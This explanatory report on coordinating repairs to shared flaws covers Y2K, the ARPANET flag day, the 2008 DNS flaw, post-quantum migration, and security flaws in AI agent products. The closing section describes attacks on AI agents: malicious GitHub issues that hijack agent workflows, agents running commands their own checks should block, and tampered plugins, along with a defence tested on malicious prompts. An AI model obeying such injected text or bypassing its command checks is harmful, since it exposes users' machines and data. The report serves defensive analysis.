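The Council's monitoring centre operated around the clock from 30 December to 3 January, according to Nextgov's *President's Y2K council disbands* (2000). Many companies kept extra staff on duty or switched to manual operation. A US military intelligence satellite system failed shortly after midnight Greenwich time, and warning systems for dangerous winds failed at several US airports. Koskinen says Japan lost the ability to monitor safety systems at its nuclear plants. The Senate committee's less alarming list mainly describes faults in weather reporting, data handling and other supporting systems.

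Organisations repaired most failures quickly, though a few lasted for weeks.

| What failed | How long the trouble lasted |
|---|---|
| Cash registers and other systems at the chocolate maker Godiva in New York | Under three hours |
| Communications between two banks in Sudan | Two days |
| Breath-testing instruments used by Hong Kong police | Up to ten days |
| Seven of eight police dispatch servers in the Navajo Nation | Until 19 January |
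| Utility bills for 20,000 customers in Manatee County, Florida | Bills went out a month late |

The committee drew these reports from sources it considered reliable but couldn't confirm each one or prove that Y2K was the cause. The Manatee bills went wrong because of changes meant to prevent Y2K errors. New software also introduced so many mistakes into the government pages of Milwaukee's telephone directory that the publisher agreed to reprint those pages.

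In other cases, a repair existed but people hadn't installed it. Some shops charged customers' credit cards more than once because they had ignored a free upgrade to their payment software. A small trucking firm in Portland lost access to its accounts for a similar reason.

Umpleby reports that Y2K managers at a conference later in January classed 80% of failures as insignificant, 16% as brief interruptions to a service and 4% as significant interruptions. The true number of failures is unknown, because companies had no reason to publicise faults they could fix quietly. Thirty-two countries, including Australia, Britain and Germany, reported no incidents on the Center's website, although news services had found some in those countries.

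Even so, the outcome was better than many experts had expected. In 1998, Anderson told Cambridge University that there was perhaps a 5% chance of serious national disruption, and only a 20% chance that Y2K would do no measurable economic damage. In February 1999, the Senate committee wrote that it could not predict what would happen because the data did not exist. By November 1999, Koskinen expected the main US infrastructure to work but warned that "not every system will be fixed", according to International Information Programs' *Y2K Council Chairman Koskinen on Year-end Preparations* (1999).

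### Was the effort necessary?

*The Y2K scare* (Quiggin, 2005) argues that most of the money spent specifically on Y2K was unnecessary. Australia spent an estimated A$12 billion, although Quiggin, an economist, suspects this figure is too high. Italy's official Y2K body did not meet until February 1999, and its head estimated that only 15% of Italians knew what the problem was. Much of Eastern Europe did almost nothing. Yet none of these countries suffered serious disruption, and small firms and schools in English-speaking countries that had ignored the problem also reopened with few difficulties. Quiggin would have repaired the most critical systems in advance and fixed the others only if they failed.

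Anderson found some support for this view before the deadline. Cambridge University had more than 150 departments, institutes and colleges, many of which resembled small or medium-sized businesses. They checked everything from heart monitors to building locks. Some medical scanners needed patches, and the university replaced several radiation counters and alarm systems. But Anderson concluded that none of the faults they found would have seriously disrupted the university's work, even if nobody had dealt with them until January. This forecast relied largely on the departments' own reports, and it is weak evidence about banks or power grids.

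The number of computers in each country can't explain why some spent so much less on preparation than others. The Center's spending index, which adjusts for the number of automated systems, ranged from $2 in Bulgaria to $318 in Sweden, though Bulgaria's systems may have been simpler or less connected. Computers were also common in Italy, one of the less prepared countries. Quiggin also points out that countries with older software should have had more trouble, since that software was more likely to contain the fault.

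Late starters may instead have borrowed repairs from those who began earlier. If so, their repairs would have been real, but faster and cheaper. Essential services provide good evidence of this. When Italy's coordinator contacted the main utilities, they replied that they had already fixed the problem. Multinational companies had been working with them, apparently without telling the government. Only six to eight manufacturers made the control systems that caused most concern in power, water and gas networks, so test results for one product could help its users everywhere.

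Small Italian organisations had very little trouble, and repairs borrowed from others don't explain why. Court computers did stop working in Naples and Venice, a court in Bari accidentally erased its 1999 data, and about 20 small town governments reported problems, but this was far less disruption than predicted.

Quiggin asks why Australia didn't also wait and borrow, if borrowing worked so well. Waiting might have been cheaper for Australia alone, but it could not have worked for everyone, because the late starters relied on tools and test results that others had paid for. They could learn from others which equipment needed repair, but they still had to do most of the work of repairing their own systems, such as payroll.

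Testing of embedded chips, the small processors inside equipment such as lifts and pumps, shows how valuable that knowledge was. In late 1998 and early 1999, forecasters expected 2 to 3% of these chips to fail. Tests in the last quarter of 1999 suggested that only 0.001% would. Much of the earlier checking had therefore been unnecessary, but organisations learned this only through checking that some of them had done.

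Defenders also cite faults found in testing. If the repairs prevented a disaster, there should be records of faults that would have stopped essential services without them. Umpleby reports that in spring 1999, engineers learned that reactor monitoring systems in Russia and Ukraine couldn't handle the new date. Without repairs, the reactors would have had to shut down in winter, while still needing electricity to keep their cores cool. A software engineer who replied to a later essay by Quiggin recalled finding faults in programs for medical laboratories that served millions of patients. Such cases are persuasive, but nobody systematically counted them or worked out what would have happened without the repairs.

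In surveys before the deadline, more than 70% of companies said they had already experienced Y2K faults, and the public had noticed almost none of them. The President's Council used this to explain why so few small businesses reported trouble in January, saying that they had probably fixed their faults too quickly for anyone else to notice. If that explanation is right, there should have been many small failures with few lasting effects. The Senate committee's list fits this reasonably well. It includes malfunctions at more than 15% of small businesses in France and computer failures at about 5% of private firms in Britain.

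Quiggin notes that most small firms fixed problems when they occurred. The same approach would have been dangerous for a large bank, because rewriting a complex accounting system can take years. Quiggin also relies too heavily on the absence of critical failures during 1999, when many organisations had already begun their 2000 financial year. Those organisations had probably repaired the programs that would fail first.

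Quiggin blames the overspending on incentives. Managers who left a fault alone would get little credit for saving money but might face blame or a lawsuit if something broke, while those who paid for unnecessary checks could always say the checks had worked. Quiggin argues that this pressure was strongest in English-speaking countries, where people could more easily sue. The spending figures only partly support this argument. Sweden had the highest figure in the Center's index, and some analysts thought Denmark and the Netherlands had spent as much per person as the United States.

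The evidence favours extensive repairs to large systems that depended on dates, and a much lighter approach for small firms and ordinary equipment. In his essay *Y2K*, written 25 years after the event, Quiggin accepts that the work mattered for critical systems in large organisations, but still thinks that applying the same approach everywhere wasted a lot of money. It is impossible to say how much. Australia's 17-page official account of its programme did not compare costs with benefits.

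### What remained afterwards

Some of the repairs were temporary. A program that used windowing with a pivot of 20 would read the year 2020 as 1920, so it needed another repair or a replacement before then. The Senate committee warned of this in 2000. It also noted that most repairs outside the United States had simply set clocks back, which left the original fault in place. A separate date problem will arise in 2038, when the time counters in some Unix systems reach their maximum value.

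The groups that had coordinated the work soon disbanded. The Senate committee disbanded on 29 February 2000, and the International Y2K Cooperation Center closed the next day. The President's Council kept watching for leap-year errors until it ended on 31 March, according to The IT Law Wiki. The Senate committee had wanted the new partnerships to continue, and thought a similar international body could help with future computer problems.

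Koskinen later said that about 120 countries still had a designated contact for information technology, and that groups of countries in South America, Africa and Eastern Europe were still working together. But no permanent body took over organising repairs across countries and industries. Koskinen thought that information security was the next great shared risk, but that it would probably take a major failure to make everyone treat it as a priority.

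## Three shorter cases: ARPANET in 1983, DNS in 2008 and post-quantum cryptography

The Year 2000 repair combined a fixed deadline, self-interest and outside pressure, so we can't tell from it how much each contributed. In 1983, ARPANET's owner set a deadline and could disconnect anyone who missed it. In 2008, software makers released fixes for a dangerous DNS flaw almost simultaneously, but server operators had no deadline for installing them. Encryption that a future quantum computer could break is now being replaced, with official target dates, but nobody knows when such a computer will exist.

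### ARPANET: a date set by the network's owner

The ARPANET was a research network that the US Defense Department paid for and ran. Its computers, known as hosts, exchanged data through a protocol called NCP, which was inadequate for the department's newer radio and satellite networks. In 1973, researchers began work on its replacement, TCP and IP, which the department adopted as the standard for all its networks of this type.

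Postel (1981), in *NCP/TCP transition plan*, set 1 January 1983 as the date for a complete switch from NCP to TCP. Engineers call a date when all participants must switch together a *flag day*. Each organisation had to start installing the new protocols on its own hosts no later than January 1982. It also had to provide new versions of remote login, file transfer and mail. Cerf (1980), in *Comments on NCP/TCP mail service transition strategy*, called mail the network's most commonly used service.

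Despite the single date, the plan spread the work over a year, during which a few relay hosts would run both protocols and connect machines that had only one. To copy a file from an old host to a new one, a user had to log in to a relay, fetch the file, and then copy it from there to the new host. Postel worried about overloading the relays and estimated the demand by multiplying the number of hosts that had only NCP by the number that had only TCP.

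| Date | Hosts with both | NCP only | TCP only | Relay demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 1982 | 20 | 178 | 2 | 356 |
| July 1982 | 95 | 90 | 40 | 3,600 |
| September 1982 | 100 | 85 | 45 | 3,825 |
| December 1982 | 155 | 20 | 70 | 1,400 |
| 31 December 1982 | 170 | 0 | 80 | 0 |
| 1 January 1983 | 0 | 0 | 250 | 0 |

Hosts that ran both NCP and TCP needed no relay, which kept demand for relays manageable. If 100 of the first 200 hosts had run only NCP and the other 100 only TCP, 10,000 pairs of hosts would have needed a relay. Postel called these projections speculative, and later accounts of the real number of hosts range from about 200 to about 400.

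The plan was for every ARPANET host to have TCP before 1 January 1983, so that the only step left that day was to remove NCP. The Defense Department could decide when the overlap between the two protocols ended, but nobody can do that for IPv4 and IPv6.

Many organisations fell behind anyway. Vint Cerf, who helped to design TCP and IP, later recalled that the managers blocked NCP across the network for one day in the middle of 1982. Hosts that had TCP kept working, while users of the others were cut off and complained. Some organisations still doubted that the managers were serious, so the managers blocked NCP again that autumn for two days. They turned it off for good on 1 January 1983. Many hosts weren't ready, so the managers had to grant temporary exemptions, and the stragglers took several more months to switch.

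In the ten-operator coordination game, an operator that adopts alone ends up 4 behind. But if staying out means losing a network connection worth 5, adopting is the better choice even for an operator that expects nobody else to do it. The threat of disconnection also overcomes free riding, because an operator in that situation loses only 3 by adopting. The threat works only if operators believe it, which is presumably why the managers carried it out twice in advance.

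The department had other advantages. It was dealing with a few hundred machines, and organisations with the same model of computer could use the same software. This mattered because a threat could make an organisation start work but couldn't supply the software it needed. Postel listed thirteen versions of the new protocols for different machines, at least one of them written under a Defense Department contract. Several were unfinished, and some earlier versions had skipped basic steps such as checking whether data had arrived damaged.

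### DNS: a joint release, then thousands of separate installations

The Domain Name System (DNS) translates names such as example.com into numerical addresses. A laptop usually sends its query to a *resolver*, a server that belongs to its access provider or employer. The resolver queries the servers responsible for the name and stores the answer for a while. In 2008, most resolvers recognised a genuine reply mainly by a 16-bit number that matched the query, so a forged reply had a one in 65,536 chance of matching. The forged reply also had to arrive before the real one, because the resolver stored the real answer and sent no further queries about that name for hours or days.

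Early that year, the security researcher Dan Kaminsky found a way to avoid the wait. An attacker could ask a resolver about a series of made-up names in the same domain, and each question gave a new chance to forge a reply. A successful forgery could also include a false address for the servers responsible for the domain. If the domain belonged to a bank, the attacker could then redirect website visits and email to the bank from everyone who used that resolver.

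The weakness lay in the way DNS worked, so the products of many companies shared it. The agreed remedy was to send each question from a randomly chosen port and reject any reply that came back to a different one. A forger would then have to guess up to 16 more bits, for a total of up to about four billion combinations. Daniel Bernstein's program djbdns had used random ports for years, but most vendors had seen no pressing reason to do the same.

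Kaminsky took the problem to Paul Vixie, an engineer who had long worked on BIND, the most widely used DNS server program. On 31 March 2008, sixteen people met at Microsoft's headquarters to plan a response. The companies agreed to wait for one another before releasing their fixes, because attackers could have studied an early fix and used what they learned against the other companies' customers. Microsoft, Cisco, the maker of BIND and several others released their fixes on 8 July, fourteen weeks after the meeting, and Apple followed at the end of the month.

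Vendors could release the fix together because a small number of them wrote most of the world's DNS software and their engineers could fit in one room. The fix also revealed little about the attack, since random ports protect against several kinds of forgery. Kaminsky planned to explain the flaw on 6 August and asked other researchers not to speculate publicly until then. Thirteen days after the release, on 21 July, one researcher published a guess that was nearly right, and a security company that knew the details posted them by mistake. Working attack code was public two days later.

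Server operators now had a free fix, the flaw had been publicised worldwide, and the method of attack was known. Kaminsky ran a website where people could test their resolver. The share of tests that showed a vulnerable resolver fell from about 86% in the first days after the release to about 52% by 24 July. Progress was slower in Austria, where the country's computer emergency team, CERT.at, found more than two-thirds of resolvers still unpatched in late July. Neither set of results describes the whole Internet, because Kaminsky's came from people who had chosen to run a test and CERT.at's covered a single country. In a November survey for the network company Infoblox, about one server in four still did not use random ports.

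Installing the fix protected a resolver's own users the same day, however many other resolvers remained vulnerable. It therefore had the incremental deployability that IPv6 lacks, which probably explains the rapid progress in July. The vulnerable share of Kaminsky's tests fell by 34 percentage points in about two weeks, whereas signed routes took about twelve years to cover half of the IPv4 Internet.

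The emergency did much less to speed up repairs in the *long tail*, the many small or unattended operators that remain after the large ones have acted. Some of them may never have heard of the flaw, and others had trouble with the fix. The first fix for BIND slowed down very busy servers, and some firewalls and address-sharing devices replaced the random ports with predictable ones, which undid the repair without the operator noticing. Large operators could be slow too. In late July, attackers poisoned an AT&T resolver in Texas and sent some of its users to a fake Google page.

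Random ports made forgery harder, but resolvers still could not verify that an answer was genuine. DNSSEC, a system of signed DNS records, makes this possible, but only if the domain's owner signs the records and the resolver checks the signatures. Operators signed the top level of DNS in July 2010, but most domains still have no signatures. As with address sharing and IPv6, a quick fix that each operator could apply alone made a more thorough one much less urgent.

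### Post-quantum cryptography: a deadline without a known threat date

Most secure connections on the Internet have long depended on two mathematical problems that ordinary computers can't solve in a reasonable time. The encryption system RSA relies on the difficulty of factoring very large numbers, and *elliptic-curve* systems rely on a problem about points on a curve. A large enough quantum computer could solve both, but nobody has built one or knows when someone will. *Post-quantum cryptography* uses other problems that should be hard for quantum computers too. NIST, the US standards agency, published its first post-quantum standards in August 2024, including ML-KEM, which lets two computers agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA, which produces digital signatures.

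Operators can't safely wait for a quantum computer that can break current encryption, because an attacker may record encrypted data today and decrypt it later. By the cryptographer Michele Mosca's rule, an operator should start migrating at least *x* + *y* years before the attack arrives, where *x* is how long the data must stay secret and *y* is how long the migration takes. A hospital that must protect records for 20 years and needs 5 years to migrate should start at least 25 years before the attack. New encryption can't protect data that somebody has already copied, so part of the damage can't be reversed.

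#### Why encryption has moved faster than signatures

Most browsers already protect against such recording with a *hybrid* method called X25519MLKEM768, which combines an elliptic-curve key exchange with ML-KEM, so an attacker has to break both to read the data. According to *An AI-found attack on lattice cryptography* (2026), a survey of that autumn's news by the anoni.net community, this method is the default in Chrome and Edge from version 131, in desktop Firefox from 132 and in Safari from 26.

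The browser uses the method only if the website also supports it, and otherwise falls back on the older one. A website can therefore turn it on without losing any visitors. Most visitors with a recent browser get the protection immediately, because a few browser makers have already added support for billions of people. By late October 2025, Cloudflare was reporting that more than half of the human traffic it handled used post-quantum encryption. In June 2026, about 45% of the relays in Tor, a network that hides who is talking to whom, supported the hybrid method. The Tor figure covers only the network's outermost layer of encryption, and Cloudflare's covers only its own customers' sites, so the share across the whole Internet remains uncertain.

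Signatures are harder to replace. A website proves its identity with a certificate that a *certificate authority* has signed. If a bank obtains a post-quantum certificate but browsers still accept the old kind, an attacker who can forge old signatures can still impersonate the bank with an old-style certificate. The bank's change protects its visitors only once browsers refuse old certificates, and browsers can't do that until nearly every other site has changed, which most have not begun to do. Networks that adopt BGPsec have the same problem with unsigned routes. Waiting is less dangerous than with encryption, because a forged certificate is useful only during a live attack, not against recorded traffic.

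Many devices use a built-in key to check that new software comes from the manufacturer, and it may be impossible to change this method of checking after purchase. The NSA, the US agency that protects classified government networks, warns that buyers who overlook this may have to replace the hardware.

#### The lattice results of November 2026

ML-KEM and ML-DSA rely on problems about *lattices*, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography by an internal version of Claude. One contains a new attack, and the other three support the security of some lattice systems. *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reported that rumours had circulated for two weeks before publication, including false claims that someone had broken RSA.

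The attack is a quantum algorithm for *module lattices*, the structured kind of lattice that the two NIST standards use. Its running time is *quasi-polynomial*, meaning it grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size but much more slowly than an exponential. Anthropic sent the results to several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers, two weeks before publication. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) found that the new method needs vastly more computation against the two standards than the best earlier attacks, which were already far from feasible. Even 2<sup>1000</sup> quantum operations, a number about 300 digits long, would be far too few to break the smallest versions of the standards.

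This is possible because the speed-up appears as each structured component of the lattice gets larger. ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep that size fixed at 256 and become stronger by adding more components, so the new attack needs much more computation. The panel still expects somebody to improve the attack soon, and does not know whether improvements will ever reduce the computation needed to break the standards.

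CIRG advised operators not to treat this as a reason to wait for a better design, as they might with the unfinished standards for checking Internet routes. Its reason was that the systems in use today would fall to a much smaller quantum computer than the new attack requires. It recommended choosing the strongest version of the standards that each application can support, combining methods with different mathematical foundations, and building systems so that operators can replace a method quickly. Being able to replace a method quickly would make a wrong choice less harmful, and so reduce the benefit of waiting. The panel also asked for additional standards based on a wider range of designs, even if they are less efficient. NIST (2026) said on 3 December that it remained confident in its existing standards, and told organisations to accelerate their migration "aggressively", starting with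 the most critical systems.

#### A warning without details

A second discovery, unrelated to the four papers, caused more alarm. On 2 December, the NSA urged everyone who runs or supplies national security systems to speed up the change immediately. It explained that AI companies had privately reported weaknesses in some of the cryptography now in use. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) quotes a joint statement by three US agencies, which added that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that British and Australian agencies also called for faster adoption. So did eight large technology companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft.

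Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies are withholding their methods, though they acknowledge that other laboratories are also advancing.

Outsiders have had to guess which systems are weak. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a post in which the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda inferred that 256-bit elliptic curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". Valsorda also suspected that the attack needs only ordinary computers, since AI companies had found it and nobody had mentioned progress on quantum machines. The NSA's guidance had asked operators to look for those curves but still allowed RSA and a larger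 curve for now. The security firm Bitsight read the NSA's list as an inventory, not a claim that anything on it was broken. Valsorda's inference is reasonable but unproven. Even if it is right, the ML-KEM half of the hybrid method still protects browser traffic.

#### Which deadlines can bind

| Who set the date | Date | What is due |
|---|---|---|
| NSA | 1 January 2027 | New purchases for national security systems must meet its post-quantum rules, with some exceptions |
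| Google | 15 March 2027 | Chrome stops trusting certificate authorities that use P-256, a 256-bit curve |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | First half of 2027 | Both companies finish moving their own systems |
| Britain's NCSC | 1 January 2031 | Organisations finish their highest-priority changes |
| Japan | 2035 | Government agencies finish the change, in principle |

The first of these dates was less than a month away when the warning came (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). The NSA sets the rules for what the owners of national security systems may buy, so a supplier that ignores the date risks losing their business. The NCSC, the British government's cybersecurity agency, called for urgent action but did not change its timetable, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC Post-Quantum Cryptography Advice*. Anthropic and OpenAI, which know what the weaknesses are,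 brought their own migrations forward by several years. Their haste is some evidence that the problem is serious, although both companies also have unusually valuable secrets to protect.

Chrome's deadline most resembles the ARPANET's. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) announced that after 15 March 2027, Chrome will show a full-page warning to anyone who visits a site with an affected certificate. Few businesses can tolerate that, and a site can avoid the warning by getting a new certificate, whatever other sites do. But the rule only moves sites away from one suspect curve. It does not require post-quantum signatures. Chrome and the certificate authorities are still testing a new type of certificate for those, which they hope to offer early in 2027. Google also has no such control over a factory's machines or a company's internal network.

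For systems without such a gatekeeper, a target date gives managers a reason to ask for a budget, but missing it has no immediate effect. A payroll program with an unrepaired date fault would have failed visibly in January 2000. A company still using vulnerable encryption in 2031, by contrast, will probably find that everything works as before, and it may never find out if somebody has been recording its traffic.

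## Security flaws shared by many AI agent products

The makers of DNS software fixed their shared flaw together in 2008. Makers of AI agent products did not do the same for their two best-documented shared flaws in 2026. In the first case, the companies disagreed about whether there was a flaw. In the second, four vendors needed the same small fix but acted separately, and two still had no fix by late September.

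### The dispute over starting local tools

Many MCP servers run on the user's computer. The AI application starts a server by running a command, then exchanges messages with it through its standard input and output, a method called STDIO. The official software kits run whatever command the application gives them. If the command doesn't start an MCP server, the kit reports an error, but the command has already run. A product that lets outsiders influence the command therefore lets them run programs on its machine.

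The security company OX Security found the problem in GPT Researcher, an open-source research tool, and traced it to the kits. It repeatedly asked Anthropic, which still maintained the kits, to limit what they would run, for example to servers declared in advance or commands on an approved list. OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers*, published in spring 2026, argues that one such change would instantly protect every product built on the kits.

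Anthropic declined, calling the behaviour "expected" and saying that developers were responsible for checking any input that reached the command. It did not object when OX announced that it would publish its findings. By early May, the company had only updated its security guidance to tell developers to take care with STDIO, according to Muncaster's *AI Autopsy* (2026).

A software developer made the best case for Anthropic's position in a comment on the Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol includes a critical remote code execution vulnerability*. STDIO exists to run local commands, and restricting them could stop legitimate servers from starting. If an attacker supplies both the command and the server, a stricter development kit would not help, because the attacker can put the harmful code in the server instead. The developer thought marketplaces should be responsible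 for keeping such servers out.

This is a good argument when the server itself is malicious. OX got a test version of such a server into nine of the eleven marketplaces it tried, and changing the kits would have done little to prevent that. The argument is weaker when a legitimate product passes text from a web form into the command, as in several of OX's cases. The attacker then controls only the command, so a limit in the kit could stop the attack.

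Even so, an approved list would not have fully fixed the problem. OX itself bypassed one in Upsonic, a framework for building agents, and bypassed similar protections in another product, Flowise. A change to the official kits also would not have protected everyone immediately. Majeed and colleagues found that some host applications don't use the kits, and developers who do might have kept the old version if the new one stopped their servers from starting.

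A stricter default, even one developers could turn off, would have protected many who had never thought about the problem. But the kits' maintainers would have had to handle complaints about broken setups, while much of the benefit would have gone to users of other companies' products.

Since the kits stayed as they were, OX dealt with the affected products one by one, making more than 30 reports. It lists ten products with entries in CVE, the public catalogue of known software flaws. It marks LiteLLM, Bisheng and DocsGPT as patched, six others as "reported", and Upsonic with a warning. Tom's Hardware still listed DocsGPT as unpatched, so its status may have changed around the time of publication. OX's research lead told Muncaster that the security team at Windsurf, an AI code editor, had not replied and the flaw there remained unpatched.

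Each product could protect its own users by checking its own input, just as each DNS resolver benefited from its own patch. But many developers had to learn of the problem, accept responsibility for it and find time to fix it. Kevin Curran, a professor of cybersecurity at Ulster University, told Muncaster that the problem looked more like a failure to check input in individual applications than a fault in the protocol. This did not reassure Curran, because the repair had to happen at thousands of separate points and faulty setups would therefore persist for years.

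The number of systems at risk is uncertain. OX, a security vendor that sells tools for detecting the problem, estimates that the affected packages have more than 150 million downloads, that over 7,000 affected servers are publicly accessible, and that up to 200,000 are vulnerable in total. But one installation can account for many downloads, and a server that contains the code is vulnerable only if an outsider can influence the command. OX did run commands on six live commercial platforms, so at least some products were vulnerable.

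### When vendors classify the same behaviour differently

A company that considers a behaviour normal has no reason to fix it or to request a CVE number, which many organisations rely on to learn that software they use needs an update.

In the STDIO dispute, Anthropic classed the kits' behaviour as expected, while LiteLLM patched a flaw that arose from it and that OX's list rates as critical. The two positions are compatible if the kit is supposed to run any command and the product built on it is supposed to check where the command came from. But a developer who reads that the kit is working as intended may not realise that the product needs fixing.

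OX says that the coding tools Cursor, VS Code, Windsurf, Claude Code and Gemini CLI were also vulnerable to the STDIO problem, but its list of CVE entries includes only Windsurf. Apparently, this is because only Windsurf could be attacked without any action by the user. Vendors of the other tools could argue that a user who took the necessary step had accepted the risk. Whether that is fair depends on how well the user could have understood what would happen.

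*BadVibes* (2026), a slide deck from the Black Hat security conference, covers a related kind of flaw, in which an agent runs a command that its own checks should have stopped. Researchers reported four such findings in Anthropic's Claude Code, four in Amazon's Kiro and three in Cursor. Two of the Claude Code findings received CVE numbers, and none of the others did. The findings weren't identical, so the counts don't prove that the vendors applied different standards to the same flaw. A vendor can also repair a flaw without requesting a number. Still, a customer who relied on the CVE catalogue would have learned about only two of these eleven findings, both in Claude Code.

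An assurance contract could not have settled the STDIO dispute, because the company that could make the most useful change did not think it was necessary.

### One mistake in four coding agents

Coding agents write and run software, and users can extend them with plugins from marketplaces. A marketplace can review a plugin and *pin* it by recording the reviewed version's fingerprint, so that agents install only that version. In May 2026, researchers at the security company AIR found that Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI all requested the pinned version but never checked that they had received it. Whoever controlled the plugin's code repository could supply different code, and the agent would still report installing the reviewed version. AIR named the flaw Plugin4Shell.

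According to AIR's *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026), marketplaces could not fully solve the problem because the agent fetches the plugins. A marketplace could block one form of the attack by accepting plugins only from certain code-hosting sites, but this would exclude sites that the agents officially support and wouldn't protect Gemini CLI. The agent vendors had a much easier fix, which *Plugin4Shell* describes as one line that makes the agent compare the fetched plugin with the pin and stop if they differ.

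To use the flaw, an attacker would first need to control a plugin's repository, perhaps by stealing the developer's account. AIR had earlier reported takeovers of the repositories behind 925 *skills*, another type of add-on, which affected 134,000 agents. If those figures are right, taking over a repository is not very difficult. AIR sells a plugin marketplace that it says was unaffected, so it has a commercial interest in the danger appearing serious.

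Conditions for a quick repair were unusually good because there were only four vendors, the fix was tiny, and each vendor could protect its own users without waiting for the others. AIR notified all four in June. The table combines AIR's timeline with what Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) could confirm from the vendors' pages on 27 September.

| Agent | Repair | Date | Public notice from the vendor |
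|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | Version 2.1.179 | 16 June | Release notes don't mention the flaw |
| Codex (OpenAI) | Version 0.146.0 | AIR verified it on 12 August | Changelog lists the new check |
| GitHub Copilot (Microsoft) | None reported | – | No sign of the check in its changelog |
| Gemini CLI (Google) | None planned | – | Google is moving most users to another product |

Anthropic released its fix within about two weeks of learning of the flaw, and OpenAI did so within ten weeks. Both were faster than the DNS vendors, who took fourteen weeks. But Microsoft had no reported fix nearly three months, or possibly longer, after AIR told it about the flaw, and Google told AIR on 4 August that it would not fix a product it was retiring.

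AIR could contact everyone who had to act because there were only four vendors, whereas OX had to make more than 30 reports and still couldn't reach every affected developer. The four vendors still moved at different speeds. The size of the fix can't explain the difference, and no vendor had to wait for another. The reason for Microsoft's delay is unknown. Google's decision is easier to understand, since repairing a product that most users will soon have to leave brings little benefit, but anyone who keeps using Gemini CLI remains exposed.

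Users also have to install a fix. An agent that updates itself can deliver one to people who have never heard of the flaw, but some organisations hold software at a fixed version until they have tested the next one. It is unknown how many people were running the repaired versions of Claude Code and Codex when AIR published its findings on 17 September, so the case provides little evidence about how much automatic updates speed up a repair. Automatic updates couldn't help Copilot users because Copilot had no fix.

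Users who chose when to update had little information to base that decision on. The nine notes for Claude Code's fixed version cover topics such as dropped connections and scrolling. As of 18 September, the flaw had no CVE number and none of the four vendors had published a security advisory, according to Digital Matters. GitHub's documentation described pinned plugins as unaffected by later changes in the repository.

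Saying little may have had an advantage, because a full explanation in June would have told attackers about a flaw that three other products still had. Without a joint release like the DNS vendors', each company had to choose between informing its own users and protecting its rivals' users. OpenAI's changelog named the new check, so a careful reader could have guessed at the flaw while Copilot was still unpatched.

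Plugin4Shell is one of several cases in which different vendors made similar mistakes. The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026) reports eight flaws in how seven coding agents handled settings in code they had received from others. Four were unpatched when it was published in September. SC Media's *Shell injection flaw found in 10 of 11 open-source AI agents* (2026) describes a weakness in filters for dangerous commands that only one of the eleven agents fully avoided.

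### Repairs among thousands of tool servers

Vendors' fixes can also miss copies of a faulty setup. At Black Hat 2026, the security firm Novee described how an attacker could post a malicious *issue* (a report on a software project's GitHub page) to take control of automated workflows that used agents from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI. All three companies released mitigations, according to eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026*. But SC Media's *AI coding tools vulnerable to malicious GitHub issues* reports that Novee found similar configurations in more than 100 public repositories. Each repository's owner would have to review its settings and limit what its agent could do.

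There are far more tool servers, and many belong to individual developers. In *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026) at Tongji University in Shanghai studied 53 flaws in 45 MCP servers. In 43 of the 53 cases, the server passed untrusted input to a sensitive operation, such as running a command or opening a file.

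Developers had repaired 41 of the 53 flaws, on average 37.3 days after the first public report. The other 12 were still unrepaired when the researchers stopped collecting data, and had been public for an average of 92.3 days by then. Nine of those 12 had received a reply, and three, or 5.7% of all the flaws, had received no response.

These repairs changed an average of about 204 lines of code across three files, far more than the one-line check for Plugin4Shell. Four of the 41 repairs left the server exploitable. For example, one server that converts web pages to text would fetch pages from addresses it should not have been able to reach. Its developer added a check on the addresses, but a user pointed out that attackers could still get around it.

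The sample probably makes developers look more responsive than they generally are. Shi and colleagues took 35 flaws from a February 2026 search of the US National Vulnerability Database and found the other 18 in public reports for 100 of the most popular server projects on GitHub. Someone had therefore noticed all 53 flaws, and many were in projects with an active audience. The average repair time may also combine quick fixes with a few very slow ones. It ends when the developer changes the code, so it excludes the time users took to install the new version.

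#### Moving the repair to another layer

Shi and colleagues propose SpellSmith, a system meant to reduce the danger without repairing the server. It adds warnings to the tool descriptions that the language model reads, and has the model reconsider each call before making it. They tested it with 792 malicious prompts based on the known flaws. Without any defence, 63.9% of the prompts succeeded at least once. Having the model reconsider its calls reduced this to 3.2%, and adding the warnings as well reduced it to 0.13%.

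If this works as well in practice, the company that makes an agent could protect its users from a faulty server whose developer never replies. The evidence is still limited because the tests used only one older model, GPT-4o. A more cautious model may also refuse legitimate requests. The method can't stop an attacker who contacts a server directly over the Internet, because then no model reads the warning.

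#### Servers that change without notice

Checking whether a repair has spread requires knowing which version of each server people are using. In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) collected all 21,643 servers in MCP's official public registry in August 2026, with their version histories. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one version, 51.1% had changed their description, software packages or network address between versions.

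Of these 8,900 servers, 40.6% had at least one "silent" change, in which the description or destination changed but the identifiers stayed the same. About nine in ten of the servers with silent changes had reworded their descriptions, which is often harmless. More worryingly, 370 servers had moved their remote address to a different host while keeping the same name in the registry. Most of these moves were probably routine, as Kraishan acknowledges, but neither the registry nor an installed client could distinguish a routine move from a takeover.

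The registry also doesn't record the definitions of a server's tools, such as what each tool does and what input it accepts. A developer can fix or introduce a fault in a tool without changing the registry entry, so the registry alone doesn't show which servers have fixed a shared flaw.

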